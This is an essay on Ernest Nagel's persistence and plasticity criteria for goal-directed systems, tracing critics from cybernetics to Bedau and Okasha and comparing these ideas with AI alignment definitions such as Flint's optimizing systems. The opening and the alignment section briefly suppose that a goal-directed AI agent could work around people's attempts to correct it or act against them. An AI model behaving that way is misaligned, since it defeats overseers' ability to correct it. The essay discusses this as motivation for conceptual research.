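# Ernest Nagel's persistence and plasticity criteria and the goal-directedness of AI agents

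## Nagel's account of goal-directed systems

In 1977 the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel (1901–1985) gave an account of what makes a system goal-directed, meant to cover organisms, their organs and machines. People readily say that a homing torpedo has a goal when it turns toward a ship, that the kidneys have one when they hold the water in the blood near a fixed level, and that an AI agent has one when it rewrites code until the tests pass. An AI agent here is an AI model that runs in a loop, acting through tools or a body and observing the results. Yet the goal lies in the future, and the future cannot cause the present, so it is not obvious what these descriptions mean or what would make them true.

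Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have a practical reason to ask whether an agent is goal-directed. If an agent works toward some outcome, people should expect it to look for another route when they block one, and perhaps to work around their attempts to correct it. If it has only learned outputs that happen to lead to that outcome under familiar conditions, they should expect it to stop or stray when the conditions change. Until then, the two agents may look alike. Nagel did not write about AI agents, but he defined goal-directedness by behaviour close to what would tell these two apart. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020), which turns his criteria into measurements, lists AI-driven robots among the things one could measure.

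Tugby points out in *Teleology* that a knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and that an event that never happens cannot cause anything. Some present feature of a thing must therefore make it true that the thing has a purpose, so purposes do not require the future to cause the present. Nagel considered three candidates for this feature: an intention, a program, and a way of being organised.

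### The lectures and their sources

Nagel presented his account in the John Dewey Lectures at Columbia in March 1977, under the title "Teleology Revisited". (Teleology is the study of goals, ends and functions.) *The Journal of Philosophy* published the lectures that May as two articles. *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (Nagel 1977) discusses processes that tend toward an end state, and *Functional Explanations in Biology* (Nagel 1977) discusses statements about what a part is for, such as "fish have gills in order to obtain oxygen". A 1979 volume of his essays reprinted both. Nagel had covered some of the same ground in his book *The Structure of Science* (1961), but the lectures discuss programs at greater length. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012), his former student Patrick Suppes attributes this to the spread of computers between 1961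 and 1977.

The division into two lectures reflects a real difference between functions and goals. Parts and traits have functions, while processes and behaviour have goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Nagel's account of persistence and plasticity covers only goals.

Nagel built his account from earlier ideas. The earliest came from the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, a process in which the gap between the present state and the goal state drives a correction that reduces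 the gap. Engineers had used such devices since the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines. The field of cybernetics began with the new claim that the same analysis applied to machines, animals and people.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined purposeful behaviour by narrowing down the notion of behaviour, which they took to be any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active when the thing supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful when it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully in this sense. A clock does not, even though someone designed it with a purpose and it runs in an orderly way, because it moves toward no final condition. They reserved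 the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This excludes a snake's strike at a frog, because it is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it on the way.

This gave them a reply to the old objection to teleology. They argued that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause later than its effect. The torpedo's rudder responds to the present error, the difference between where the torpedo points and where the sound of the ship comes from, so no later cause is involved. They also applied the idea to medicine. A machine that overshoots while chasing a moving light will swing back too far, then too far again, and miss. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, do something very similar when they carry a glass of water to the mouth. The three men suggested that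 the cerebellum's main job is to control this feedback.

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), wanted a description that did not depend on any particular mechanism. His central term, directive correlation, names a pattern among four items, and an automatic anti-aircraft gun can illustrate it:

- The coenetic variable is the plane's course at some early moment. Sommerhoff took the name from a Greek word for "common", because two later things both depend on it.
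- The environmental variable is where the plane is when the gun fires.
- The response is the direction in which the gun points at that same moment.
- The focal condition, his name for the goal state, is the hit.

If the plane had banked left early on, it would be somewhere else when the gun fired, and the gun, having tracked it, would point somewhere else too. The response and the environment are in directive correlation if, over a range of such variations, each position of the plane is paired with the direction that produces a hit, and a mismatched pair would produce a miss. The wider the range, the higher the degree of directive correlation. Causation runs forward in time, since the plane's earlier course causes both its position and the gun's direction. The hit serves only as the standard for distinguishing matched pairs from mismatched ones.

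The gun in this example could physically point in any direction, wherever the plane was. No law of nature ties the gun's direction to the plane's position, so the two match only because of the tracking mechanism. According to Okasha, Nagel followed Sommerhoff in making something like this independence a requirement for goal-directedness.

Nagel's other criterion, plasticity, comes from *Scientific Explanation* (1953) by the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. He proposed that goal-directed behaviour is distinguished by the variety of circumstances under which it reaches the same end, and he called this plasticity. For example, if someone closes the corridor a rat uses to reach food, a rat that then climbs, digs or swims to the food shows more plasticity than one that starves.

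### The intention, the program and the organised system

The intentional view, as Nagel called it, models all goal-directedness on a person who wants something, believes that a certain action will bring it about, and acts. The view is attractive because the intention exists before the action, so a later goal doesn't have to cause an earlier action. Nagel objected that the view covers too little. Biologists attribute goals to plants, protozoa and subsystems inside a body, and engineers attribute them to machines, though none of these has beliefs or intentions.

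The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had tried to meet this difficulty in 1976 by broadening the view. He proposed that the core idea of having a goal is wanting something, but that a broader idea applies wherever an inner state sufficiently like a want produces the process. Nagel replied that a tadpole's highly reliable development into a frog is clearly a goal-directed process. Even if some complex of genetic material inside the tadpole represents the adult frog, he doubted that this material resembles a desire or a belief in any useful sense. Okasha finds this reply strong, and it is hard to disagree, since the only apparent likeness is that both the genes and the desire come before the result and have something to do with it. Okasha grants, in Woodfield's favor, that people who speak of the tadpole's goal may still be describing it in terms borrowed from human action.

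The program view is essentially that of the biologist Ernst Mayr. For Mayr, a goal-directed process stops when it reaches its endpoint, and a program produced by evolution, chiefly instructions in the DNA, guides it there. A salmon's journey ends at the stream where it hatched, and the instructions for the journey existed before it set out. Mayr distinguished closed programs, which the genes fix, from open ones, which learning can modify. On this view, too, causes come before their effects, and the account applies to the tadpole without attributing desires to it.

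The best of Nagel's several objections is a counterexample. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the lower leg kicks. The nervous system has a built-in program for this response, yet few people would say that the kick has a goal, so having a program is not enough to make a response goal-directed. According to Suppes's report, the reflex lacks persistence, because if someone holds the leg down, nothing in the body compensates. The same nerve pathway also helps to hold a muscle at a steady length when the load on it changes, which does look like regulation, but Nagel's verdict holds for the kick considered as a movement of the leg.

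Nagel also found Mayr's distinctions hard to apply. The distinction between open and closed programs seemed clear to him in general but difficult, perhaps impossible, to draw in practice. Mayr excluded processes that simply follow natural laws, which he called "teleomatic". Nagel replied that this test, applied consistently, would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include.

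Nagel gave most weight to an objection about evidence. People who watch a bird build a nest can't see a program in it, yet they judge, reliably in Nagel's view, that the bird is working toward something. Their judgement must therefore have some other basis, and the definition of goal-directedness should follow that basis. Suppes endorsed this reasoning in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980).

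Okasha replies that the argument confuses how people find out that a process is goal-directed with what goal-directedness is. An answer to the first question is at best a rough guide to the second. People told gold from brass by colour and weight long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, but an atom is gold because it has seventy-nine protons. Similarly, goal-directedness might consist in having an internal program, even though everyone detects it by watching behaviour.

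The reply succeeds against the argument from evidence. It does not answer the knee-jerk example, which counts against the program view however anyone detects goals. Okasha himself rejects Mayr's version for a different reason: genes respond too much to their surroundings to count as a fixed set of instructions. Nagel, however, went on to define goal-directedness partly by how a system's parts are organised, and an observer of the nest cannot see that organisation either. If being unobservable disqualifies programs, it should also count against his own proposal. The premise that programs are hidden from observers is weaker still for an AI agent, because its developers can inspect the code and the model's weights, although this does not mean they can find a goal written there.

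Nagel chose the system-property view. He held that a system is goal-directed "in virtue of the organization of its parts" (quoted in Okasha), whether those parts are neurons, kidneys or gears, and whether or not anything in the system represents the goal. Commentators disagree about what sort of definition this is. Lee and McShea place Nagel among those who define goal-directedness by internal mechanism, while Okasha reads him as seeking a purely behavioural definition. Both readings are partly right, because Nagel's two main criteria are visible in a system's behaviour but the organisation that is supposed to account for them is not.

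Nagel's broader aim was to show that biology needs no special kind of explanation. Suppes points out in his review that if a goal-directed process can be defined without biological notions or words that already imply a purpose, then explanations of such processes have the same structure as explanations in physics. Tugby calls this approach reductive, since scientists may keep talking of goals but could in principle do without the word. Nagel was less sure of the category in his 1961 book. In a passage Suppes quotes, he recalled that people before Newton regarded the fall of bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the current distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis.

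### Persistence and plasticity

Both criteria are relative to a goal state, the state that someone supposes the behaviour tends toward. Bedau reports Nagel's definitions closely in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust what it does in response to internal or external events that threaten to keep it from that state.

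Lee and McShea's examples distinguish persistence from plasticity. A torpedo shows persistence when the noise of a passing pod of whales draws it off course and it then turns back toward the ship. It shows plasticity because it can reach the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west. Similarly, a student on the way to a lecture shows persistence when she stops to greet a friend and then walks on, and plasticity because she can get there from either her room or the dining hall.

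A system can have much plasticity and little persistence, or the reverse. A snake can strike at a frog from many positions, so its strike has some plasticity with respect to catching the frog. But the strike has little persistence, because the snake cannot correct it once it is under way if the frog jumps. A device that holds a single preset course against wind and current has much persistence but little plasticity, because it can reach its destination in only one way.

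The definition of persistence requires a system to recover from disturbances only "within limits." A torpedo with a jammed rudder will miss its target, and a student with a broken leg will not reach the lecture, but neither failure shows that there was no goal. A system also doesn't have to reach its goal state exactly and stay there. Bedau notes that on accounts of this kind, it need only hover around the state or draw steadily closer to it. Because the definition is this lenient, whoever applies it has to say which disturbances count and how large they may be. No system recovers from every disturbance, and one that recovers from none is not persistent, so the interesting claims are about recovery from a particular range of disturbances.

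Nagel added an independence condition to persistence and plasticity, which he called orthogonality. Apart from the balance that the system's own organisation creates, the variables that govern its behaviour must be able to take any combination of values, within limits, with no law of nature linking them. He wanted this condition to exclude cases like a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

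### Water in the blood

Nagel's standard example was the regulation of water in the blood. The goal state is a water content of about 90 per cent. Bedau describes a system with two main components: the kidneys, which take water out of the blood, and the muscles, which release water into it.

When someone drinks a large glass of water, the water content of their blood starts to rise above 90 per cent. The kidneys then remove water faster, and the muscles release it more slowly, until the content comes back down. If the same person goes for a run on a hot day and sweats, the content starts to fall, so the kidneys remove water more slowly and the muscles release more. The system is persistent because these two rates change to compensate for disturbances such as drinking and sweating, and the direction and size of the changes depend on the disturbance. It is plastic because it can reach 90 per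 cent from above or below, and through different combinations of the two rates. The compensation has limits, and the blood does not return to its usual state if the kidneys fail or the person goes for days without water.

The rate at which the kidneys work depends on the present concentration of water in the blood, not on its future level, just as the torpedo's rudder depends on the present direction of the sound. The independence condition also seems to hold. Considered apart from the body, a kidney could work fast or slowly whatever a muscle was doing. The two are coordinated because mammals are built so that both respond to the same blood.

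The example is a little less tidy than Nagel's use of it suggests. The figure of 90 per cent fits plasma, the liquid part of the blood, better than whole blood, which is nearer 80 per cent water. More importantly, physiologists now hold that the body chiefly regulates the concentration of dissolved substances, mainly salt. Cells in the brain detect this concentration, and the brain then adjusts thirst and the hormone that controls how much water the kidneys keep. In daily life the share of water and the concentration of salt move together, because more water dilutes the salt, so a system that is persistent with respect to one will look persistent with respect to the other. Finding out which is the goal state requires an intervention that separates them. A drip of strong salt solution does not lower the plasma's share of water, yet the patient becomes thirsty and the kidneys hold water back.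 This response makes much more sense if the goal state is a level of salt than if it is a level of water.

The philosopher Larry Wright used the same method in 1973, in an example that Okasha discusses. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. Wright argued that one can shine artificial light on them to establish that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, even though its function, the benefit that explains why the plankton have the habit, is something else that normally varies with the light. Wright took that benefit to be a steady supply of oxygen, and Okasha thinks it more likely to be the avoidance of predators. Watching the plankton on ordinary days could not have shown whether the goal was constant light or something that varies with it. Nagel defines what it is for behaviour to be persistent and plastic with respect to a goal state that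 someone has already named. To find out which state to name, one has to choose disturbances under which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

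## The marble in the bowl and other objections

A marble set down anywhere on the inside of a bowl will roll to the bottom, either straight down or in a spiral. Its behaviour is plastic with respect to the bottom because it can get there from different starting points and by different paths. It is also persistent, because if someone flicks it up the side, gravity pulls it back and it swings from side to side until friction brings it to rest at the bottom again. A hard enough flick will send it over the rim, but Nagel requires recovery only within limits. A pendulum caught by a gust of wind meets both criteria in the same way.

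Few people would say that the marble has a goal. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem, because they are all systems that settle into a steady state. Such systems are everywhere, and Nagel conceded that persistence and plasticity hold of "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". He thought a concept that broad would be superfluous, because it would not distinguish anything from anything else.

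Tugby wonders why Nagel did not accept the marble as goal-directed to a low degree. Nagel already held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and Rosenblueth and Wiener counted a magnetic compass as goal-directed in 1950. This reply is stronger than Nagel allowed. Every object has a temperature, and the concept is still useful because objects differ in temperature. But ranking things by degree of goal-directedness may put them in the wrong order. A marble in a deep bowl recovers from every push too weak to send it over the rim, while a student on her way to a lecture can be distracted, so a simple count of the disturbances each overcomes might rank the marble above the student.

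Bedau also objects that if every equilibrium system counted as goal-directed, a faulty system would have the wrong goal. A thermostat whose sensor reads five degrees low will persistently and plastically hold the house five degrees too hot. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have accepted this implication, since they pointed out that a weapon might be organised to kill people its designer never meant it to kill, and that its goal would then differ from the designer's. Their answer is more useful for predicting what a machine will do.

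### The independence condition and the Watt governor

Nagel's 1961 formal account, which Tugby sets out, describes persistence in terms of a system's parts. When a change in one part would take the system out of its goal state, the other parts change in ways that keep it there or bring it back.

The marble seems to fit this description if the two variables are its distance from the bottom and the force on it, since whenever the distance changes, the force changes in a way that counteracts it. The independence condition is meant to exclude the marble, because its two variables cannot take every combination of values. Near the bottom of a round bowl of radius R, the force pushing a marble of mass m back from a distance x is about mgx/R, where g is the strength of gravity, so each distance goes with exactly one force. On a graph of force against distance, the marble's possible states therefore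 lie on a line, whereas the possible states of two independent variables would fill an area.

The states of a working goal-directed system lie on a line too, because its corrections match its disturbances. Andrew Woodfield raised this objection, and Nagel answered it in 1977 with the example of the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang from hinged arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. The engine then gets less steam and slows down, so the balls drop and the valve opens again.

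While the governor is connected, each engine speed corresponds to one spread of the arms. Once someone disconnects it, Nagel observed, "any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the arms". An engineer could hold the arms wide apart by hand while the engine stood still. The two variables are linked because of how the builder connected the parts, not because of a law of nature. If a law of nature linked them, Nagel added, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed.

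Nagel spoke of known laws, so his verdicts depend on the state of science. Patrick Suppes reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* that Nagel accepted this consequence. The consequence is still odd, because a discovery in physics could change whether a system counts as goal-directed even if the system itself did not change.

### Bedau's pendulums

Okasha calls the independence requirement "somewhat obscure", and Nagel never made clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tests the possible answers on a set of unusual pendulums.

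Requiring only that any two independent variables govern the behaviour seems too weak. This excludes an idealised pendulum, which gravity alone governs, but it admits a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature of the air. Temperature and gravity are independent, so this pendulum passes, though it surely has no goal. Most real pendulums would pass as well, since their length, their mass or the resistance of the air varies a little.

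The temperature does nothing to bring the bob back, so one might require two independent restoring forces instead. The kidneys and the muscles meet this requirement in Nagel's standard example of water in the blood, but so does a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath its lowest point. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, since gravity and the magnet do not respond to each other. But it would also exclude Nagel's own example, because, as Bedau notes, the kidneys and muscles do not respond to each other either, only to the concentration of water in the blood.

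A third possibility is that the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes all the pendulums, but it also runs into Woodfield's objection and excludes nearly every real goal-directed system. Nagel's final version therefore sets aside whatever balance the system itself brings about. Nagel had shown that the governor's variables were independent by taking the system apart. Bedau replies that one can take the marble's system apart too, by shattering the bowl or slicing off its sides, so that no restoring force opposes a push on the marble. The balance depended on the structure of the bowl, just as the engine's depended on its linkage, so the marble again satisfies the independence requirement.

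As it stands, this counterexample fails. Unhitching the governor leaves both the engine's speed and the spread of the governor's arms able to vary, but slicing off the sides of the bowl makes the restoring force zero at every distance from the old bottom. Only the marble's distance can then vary, so the possible states still lie on a line.

Bending the bowl instead of breaking it repairs the argument. The laws of nature determine how hard gravity pulls a marble down a given slope, but not how steep the slope is at a given distance from the centre. That depends on the R in mgx/R, which is a property of the bowl. A potter could make a surface with any slope at any distance, including a dome from which the marble rolls away. So if distance and slope are the variables, the relation between them comes from the bowl's shape, which is part of the system's organisation, and the marble meets Nagel's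 condition as stated.

The marble still differs from the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms spread and the valve narrows, but the bowl doesn't change when the marble moves. Lee and McShea give this as Nagel's reason for excluding the ball in the bowl, which has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to each other. The requirement for such a mechanism, more than the independence requirement, rules out the marble.

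It also excludes Bedau's pendulums. In the most elaborate one, a steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the band's temperature. Bedau concludes that no amount of complexity turns a pendulum into a goal-directed system, but none of the parts he adds responds to the bob's position. Adding a sensor that measured the position and strengthened the magnet whenever the bob strayed would produce a regulator of the kind engineers build, and it is much less obvious that such a system has no goal.

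Tugby reaches a similar position by pairing negative feedback with the independence condition. Marbles and pendulums have no sensor or feedback, and it is hard to think of a feedback system in which a law of nature already links the variables.

Some awkward cases remain, such as the weathering of rocks. When the Earth warms, its rocks weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the climate over hundreds of thousands of years. The parts of this system do respond to one another, and they would not on a planet without rain. Tugby is willing to say that the rock cycle might be a goal-directed system. Others will find that absurd, but disagreement among reasonable people about this case is a smaller problem than having to count every marble as goal-directed.

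### Behaviour that is good for something

Bedau himself thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a steady engine benefits the people who use it. In his sense, a thing can benefit only if it has interests of its own, which do not depend on what anyone else thinks of it. A plant and the vortex above a bath drain both need water to keep going, but the water is good only for the plant, because the vortex cannot be better or worse off.

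Bedau supports this with a thought experiment. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, or a person who uses a marble and bowl to check how stable a surface is. The marble moves just as it did before, but it now belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau infers that the benefit has made at least part of the difference. He argues that merely joining something larger and more complicated would not be enough, because a simple equilibrium system inside a complex solar system acquires no goal.

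But the comparison changes both whether anyone benefits and whether anything responds. The animal benefits from its organ, and its nerves also register where the marble is and its muscles respond. In the solar system nobody benefits and nothing responds. Separating the two requires a machine that responds but benefits nobody, such as a self-levelling platform that keeps correcting its tilt on a planet that everyone has left. The platform still seems to be directed toward being level.

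Bedau could reply that the platform's builders meant it to be useful. He says in a note that the behaviour need not actually be of value, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. This gives the right verdict on the platform, but it brings back the intentions that Nagel had tried to do without. The account also makes value only a necessary condition, so it still doesn't define goal-directedness, and it requires a theory of which things have interests. Bedau grants that it might mean giving up a purely descriptive account of goals, although he thinks one can investigate empirically whether water makes a plant healthier. Alignment researchers most need the concept to cover an AI agent that works stubbornly toward an outcome that benefits nobody and that nobody intended, but on Bedau's account such an agent would not count as goal-directed unless it had interests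 of its own.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, keep the idea of a standard but make it one of success and failure. They start from a formulation of Nagel's and add that a goal-directed action can come too early, too late, too strongly or when nothing requires it. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that a wound exposes, rather than to the wound itself. They can therefore make mistakes, whereas a marble cannot roll downhill by mistake. A clot that forms when it should not may block an artery. Hill and colleagues hold that researchers can observe and test for such mistakes without making value judgements. However, their standard comes from what an organism needs to survive, so it suits platelets better than torpedoes.

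### Goals that do not exist

Other critics complained that accounts like Nagel's leave out too much. Lee and McShea recount that in 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal object. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. If there is no Grail, no signal from it can correct a seeker's course, so a definition that requires feedback from the goal wrongly implies that the seeker is not goal-directed. The plasticity criterion also faces a problem, because there cannot be several routes to something that does not exist.

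In 1984, Douglas Ehring added the objection that a goal can be impossible to achieve. Nagel required that a system be able to adjust its variables until it finds a combination that achieves the goal. But for centuries people tried to use a ruler and compass to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, which mathematicians have known since 1882 to be impossible. These people had a goal even though no adjustment would have achieved it.

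A defender can first reply that feedback need not come from the goal itself. The seeker of the Grail gets it from maps, rumours and empty chapels. Similarly, a torpedo steers by sound and will follow a decoy that makes the right noise. This explains how a search can be guided without a signal from the goal, but not why the goal is the Grail rather than the next chapel. Behaviour that never reaches its goal is compatible with many possible goals. In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. The defender still has to explain what makes it true that the cat is waiting for a mouse.

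One answer is that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared. Nagel made the same kind of claim about what the kidneys would have done if the blood had contained more water. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) gathers counterexamples to this answer. If the cat's owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, the cat would not catch the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it was not waiting for cream. Ehring imagined a bird of prey that means to kill but regularly only wounds, so everything it does or would do suggests that its goal is to wound.

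Adding "unless something interferes" requires saying what counts as interference. A full list would be endless, and defining interference as whatever keeps the cat from its goal would make the account circular. Philosophers who tried to define fragility by what a glass would do if struck had the same problems. Tugby therefore explores whether goal-directedness is a real power of certain systems, and truths about what they would do are symptoms of that power.

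These cases are a serious problem for a definition of goal-directedness, but much less of a problem for a method of detecting goals. An experimenter who varied what came out of the hole, with and without salmon nearby, would learn a good deal about what the cat was waiting for. Impossible goals are harder to test for, because nobody can set up a situation in which the circle can be squared. On the standard logic of counterfactuals, any claim about what would happen in an impossible situation is trivially true, so such claims can't reveal anyone's goal.

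Some philosophers in the cybernetic tradition, among them Frederick Adams, proposed that a system's goal is whatever it represents internally and compares with its present state. In a thermostat, the position of the dial would represent the goal. This view handles both the Grail and the circle, since people can represent things that do not or could not exist. But Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything, and Nagel wanted an account that held whether or not anything in the system represented the goal. A defender might use persistence and plasticity for systems that can reach their goals, and representation for systems that pursue goals they can never reach. That seems reasonable, but it would mean that "goal-directed" covers at least two different properties.

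### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Nagel had similar doubts himself. In the 1961 passage on falling bodies and rising smoke, which Suppes quotes, he added that we might often classify the same system differently depending on our perspective and our assumptions about its structure. The marble supports his point, since it fails the independence condition if we describe it by distance and force but passes if we describe it by distance and slope.

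Okasha goes further and gives three reasons to doubt that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class that exists whether or not anyone defines it. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term. The supposed members of the class have little in common, and knowing how a salamander regrows a limb does not help explain how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that people tend from early childhood to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps these processes belong together only because they all remind people of someone pursuing a goal.

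The argument from variety is weaker than it looks, because Nagel's account concerns how parts are organised, not what they are made of, so we should expect mechanisms to differ. Some knowledge also carries over from one kind of system to another. For example, the pattern of overshooting that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described in machines helped them understand patients with damage to the cerebellum. It is less clear whether anything similar connects either case to a tadpole's growth into a frog. Okasha thinks the most promising candidate for a natural kind is systems whose behaviour is partly produced by an inner representation of the goal, and he leaves open whether tadpoles have one.

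Bedau had already argued against making goal-directedness depend on human interest. If it did, there would have been no goal-directed systems before there were people, and organisms that nobody has discovered would have no goals. And someone who cared a great deal about a marble's return to the bottom of its bowl would not give it a goal by caring. These objections work against the view that a system has a goal when somebody takes an interest in it, but not against a more careful version of Okasha's suggestion, on which a process belongs to the class if it would remind people of someone pursuing a goal, were they to see it. Undiscovered organisms could meet that test, and caring about a marble is different from being reminded of a person.

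Even on that version, much remains objective. Whether the kidneys hold back water when someone sweats does not depend on how anyone sees the process, and neither does the size of the disturbance from which the blood can recover. But the decision to class kidneys, salmon and tadpoles together and leave marbles out might depend on human psychology.

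## Definitions of a goal-directed AI system compared with Nagel's

Nagel's most direct connection to AI is through the biologist Daniel McShea. McShea takes persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directed behaviour and credits them to Nagel and Sommerhoff, but he rejects Nagel's explanation of them. Nagel thought a system has these features because of how its parts are organised, whereas McShea, in his field theory, attributes them to something larger that surrounds the system.

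### Guidance from an outside field

*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes three levels. The middle level is the thing that moves or changes, such as a sea turtle heading for the beach where it hatched. The lower level consists of the mechanisms inside the turtle, such as its nerves and muscles. The upper level is a field, a large physical structure that surrounds and influences the turtle, in this case the Earth's magnetic field. Because the field is present everywhere the turtle might be, it can guide the turtle back after a storm (persistence) and from many starting points (plasticity).

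Babcock and McShea's best evidence comes from dung beetles, which roll a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line before other beetles can steal it. Beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to a straight line, but they lost their direction when experimenters fitted them with shields that hid the night sky. Babcock and McShea argue that someone who studied only the insides of a beetle could not explain how it keeps its direction.

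Under Babcock and McShea's theory, even a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally. They accept this result, which Nagel introduced his independence condition to avoid. McShea and Babcock (2024) extend the theory to machines in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*. A homing torpedo moves inside the field of sound around a ship, and they suggest that a self-driving car follows microwave fields from cell towers to its destination.

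The car example shows a problem with Babcock and McShea's claim that the field is a turtle's only source of information about the way to its beach. Two cars side by side receive the same signals but drive to different addresses if their passengers entered different ones. The signals help each car determine where it is, but the destination is stored in the car. Similarly, two turtles that hatched on different beaches will set off in different directions from the same patch of sea, so the field cannot be their only source of information. Babcock and McShea are right that a turtle needs some outside signal to correct its course. But what makes one beach the goal rather than another is inside the turtle, which is closer to Nagel's view.

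### Whether a machine can want anything

McShea (2013) applied field theory to AI in *Machine wanting*. He starts from the premise that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not propositions. A chain of pure logic can end only in a proposition, never in a want. A machine that performed only logic would therefore want nothing, and McShea concludes that its behaviour would not be goal-directed either.

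The idea goes back to David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. McShea's web page on teleology illustrates it with a purely logical being that meets a charging bear. The being deduces that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing, because these facts do not imply that it should care.

The premises are plausible, and they show that nobody can derive a want from facts alone. But a computer is a physical object, not a chain of logic, and some of its states turn motors or send messages. A chess program plays whichever move scores highest because its programmers built it to, without any premise about the value of winning. Hume's argument implies that something besides reasoning has to supply the drive, and here the programmers supplied it. McShea could reply that picking the highest score is not wanting. That may be so, but a torpedo is goal-directed under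 his own theory, even though it wants nothing either.

McShea also proposes an account of wanting, which is more useful for thinking about current systems. He suggests that human wanting involves a behaviour-generating mechanism contained within a larger neural field. This would explain why wants change more slowly than thoughts, and why people cannot simply decide to want different things. He allows that the containment could be virtual, in which case an ordinary computer might simulate a want. However, he suspects that physical containment works better and may require new hardware.

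If virtual containment is enough, an AI agent's instructions might qualify as a field. They stay in place throughout a long task, including its detours, and influence every step. McShea similarly describes a trip to the post office in which the want persists through a phone call and a closed road. But some agents can rewrite their own instructions, whereas a want, on his account, resists change from within.

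### What alignment researchers look for

Alignment researchers began studying goal-directedness because they worried that AI could be dangerous. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* presents the argument that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, so even a slightly wrong goal would lead them to act against people. This argument applies only to systems that have goals, so researchers needed a way to tell which ones do.

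The standard mathematics of choice describes an agent as maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. This did not provide a definition of a goal-directed system, because any behaviour can be described this way. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else.

By around 2020, alignment researchers had proposed several stricter tests. Not every utility function should count as a goal, and we should be able to predict a system's behaviour better by attributing a goal to it than by describing its workings. The more goal-directed a system is, the further ahead it should plan and the more efficiently it should pursue its goal. Above all, it should adapt when its environment changes. Psychologists use a similar test to tell goal-directed behaviour from habit. A rat that keeps pressing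 a lever for a food that has since made it ill is acting from habit.

These researchers cite Daniel Dennett more than any other philosopher. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them predicts its behaviour well. The researchers reached Nagel's first two criteria without drawing on Nagel, since a system that adapts to changed surroundings has to recover from disturbances and find new routes. Requiring adaptation also excludes the twitching robot, because nothing brings it back if someone pushes it off its usual sequence of twitches. Their list includes looking ahead and being efficient, which have no counterpart in Nagel's account, and the kidneys do not look ahead. The list omits Nagel's independence condition, but the demand for better predictions excludes some of the same cases. Newton's laws already predict a marble's path, so attributing a goal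 to the marble does not improve the prediction.

The definition in Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) comes closest to Nagel's, though Flint draws on dynamical systems theory rather than on Nagel. He defines an optimizing system as one that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a broad basin, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. The broad basin corresponds to Nagel's plasticity, and the recovery from perturbations corresponds to his persistence.

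One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with an estimate of 1, then repeatedly calculates which direction would reduce the error and moves the estimate slightly that way. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it can still arrive at 1.41421356, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. The program recovers only "within limits", to use Nagel's phrase, although Flint writes as though any number would do. If the new estimate is −1, the program in his essay settles on minus the square root of two, and if it is 30, the estimates grow without limit.

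Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the two together can also overcome a barrier across the slope. He sees a continuous range between the two cases. A table of moving billiard balls is not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where the balls come to rest.

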